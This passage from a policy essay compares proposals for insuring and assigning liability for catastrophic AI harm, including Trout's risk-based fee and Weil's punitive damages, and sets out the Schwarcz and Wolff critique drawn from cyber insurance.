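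Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 15% will choose 0.1%, and 30% do, those who chose it score log(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.69. An answer half as common as predicted scores −0.69. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

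The method works only if respondents expect most others to be honest. Trout would make most of the respondents independent experts, and might ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even honest, careful experts can be wrong by a large factor, as the government's 1975 reactor study shows.

The fees would help to pay for safety research, which every developer can use and which each therefore has reason to leave to the others. The government would top up developers' contributions by a formula that favours projects with many backers:

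total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. With so few developers, collusion is an obvious danger, and Trout's proposal would need penalties to prevent it.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also helped write the catastrophe bond proposal, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system killed a million people, damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Ordinary liability would therefore give the developer no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even larger.

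Weil would have courts act earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, a court would add punitive damages for any uninsurable risk that the incident revealed. Suppose a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 10% chance of causing a minor accident through the same fault. To make the developer face the full risk, the court would have to award:

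$1 billion ÷ 10% = $10 billion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the sort of incident that might lead to such a claim, because a court could ask how much worse it might have been.

Trout doubts that courts could do this well. If a jury thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would fall to $1 billion, and nobody could show which figure was right. He adds that such large awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that a suitable smaller accident might never happen, and that developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. His own fee also depends on guessed probabilities, but it would apply the same estimate to every developer in advance. Weil's damages have the advantage of depending on what a particular developer did, whereas the fee depends mainly on computing power.

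Punitive damages would leave no money for the victims of an actual catastrophe. They could also make ordinary AI liability harder to insure. Trout, Weil and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether to limit punitive damages for that reason or expand them.

### Where the comparisons hold

Each proposal assumes that catastrophic AI harm resembles some risk that insurers already know. The table compares it with the two main cases.

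| | Terrorism after 2001 | Cyber attacks and failures | Catastrophic AI harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss record | a few large attacks | many ordinary claims, no true catastrophe | none |
| Common cause across policies | many insured buildings in one district | shared software and cloud services | three companies supply models for over 80% of deployments |
| Unpriced cover | in most commercial policies until the attacks | mostly in property policies until about 2020 | in most policies that might respond |
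| Main buyers | owners and employers everywhere | businesses of every kind | a few developers, for the largest losses |
| Speed of change | attackers adjust to defences | attackers can change methods within months | agents' task length doubles about every four months |
| Main type of loss | property, lost income and injuries | lost income, data and ransoms | liability to other people |
| Largest loss | a nuclear attack, beyond insurers' capital | possibly beyond insurers' capital | possibly human extinction |

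AI risk is most like cyber risk in that one failure could lead to claims on many policies. Insurers of businesses that use AI could count how many customers depend on each model, as cyber insurers try to do with cloud providers. But they could do little to spread the risk if most customers chose the same three suppliers.

Inspection is easier with so few developers, since an insurer could employ specialists for each one. But five companies' premiums cannot cover a large loss the way millions of drivers' premiums can, and the five are rivals that may resist showing one another their systems. AI also changes faster than a reactor, which stays much the same for decades. According to Trout and colleagues, claims data may take a year to reach insurers' models, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

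Liability matters because a developer doesn't need insurance against harm it can't be made to pay for. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, scholars argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. California's next AI law did little to create liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million.

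*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes following nuclear law more closely. Developers alone would be liable, up to a fixed maximum, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Trout suggests that raising the maximum much above $200 billion would not make developers more careful. A maximum makes the liability easier to insure, but victims bear any losses above it.

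A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived, a problem that nuclear power never posed on the same scale. Trout and colleagues report that companies linked to AI account for about three-quarters of the returns on the main American share index since late 2022.

### Regulation through insurers

Several of these schemes rely on insurers to make AI safer as well as pay for damage. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this reliance is misplaced, using cyber insurance as their evidence. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help the cyber insurance market grow, expecting insurers to learn which precautions worked and reward customers who took them.

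Insurers struggled to collect the data, because most victims could keep attacks private and attackers kept changing their methods. Some insurers also avoided recording how an attack happened, in case people suing their customers obtained the report. Insurers could use questionnaires to find out whether a firm encrypted its data, but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers ended up pricing by revenue and industry, so a company could not lower its premium by improving its security.

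Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers, because developers disagree about how to make their systems safe. Cyber insurers could build expertise within one kind of policy, whereas AI losses are spread across many. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. The United States took ten years after the 2012 meeting to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber attacks.

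Trout replies that an insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover even if it cannot price that precaution, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor login. Charging a premium that grows with use could also help, because competition pushes developers to release products too quickly, and this would slow them down. He adds that a government agency would face the same shortage of expertise as insurers.

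The argument about pricing is weak for the largest developers. A $200 million premium would be about 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its June 2026 rate. Conditions would have more force under a compulsory scheme, since a developer that lost its cover could not operate legally. But the mutual would then decide whether its own members could stay in business.

The nuclear industry gives some reason to think that companies can discipline one another. Its safety institute, which inspects plants, once helped remove a utility's chief executive by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings he had ignored. But the industry's own discipline depended heavily on a regulator with power over licences, so the case is poor evidence for relying on a mutual alone.

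The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Trout expects a broad requirement for small AI policies to achieve little, and he does not claim that insurance can replace regulation. They disagree mainly about a compulsory mutual for a handful of developers. Cyber insurance is weak evidence about such a mutual because it has many competing insurers and its customers buy voluntarily.

### Harms that no payer can make good

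Some harms would exceed even a government's resources. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States, about a third of a year's national output. If an AI system helped someone start a comparable epidemic, the government could borrow to support survivors, but no payment could reverse the deaths, which would make up much of the loss.

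Other harms have no clear claimant or culprit. Schwarcz and Wolff consider mass job losses uninsurable. Courts also struggle with damage that many companies spread thinly across society, because victims cannot show which company caused their share. Price-Anderson and the compulsory mutual would pay nothing for such harms unless lawmakers first made someone liable for them.

After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout's fee and Weil's punitive damages could still affect a developer's decisions beforehand, because both take money from the company while it and the courts still exist. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring smaller risks connected with extinction may help to control the risk of extinction itself. That would work only if the smaller accidents have the same causes as an extinction event would, and there is no record to check this against.
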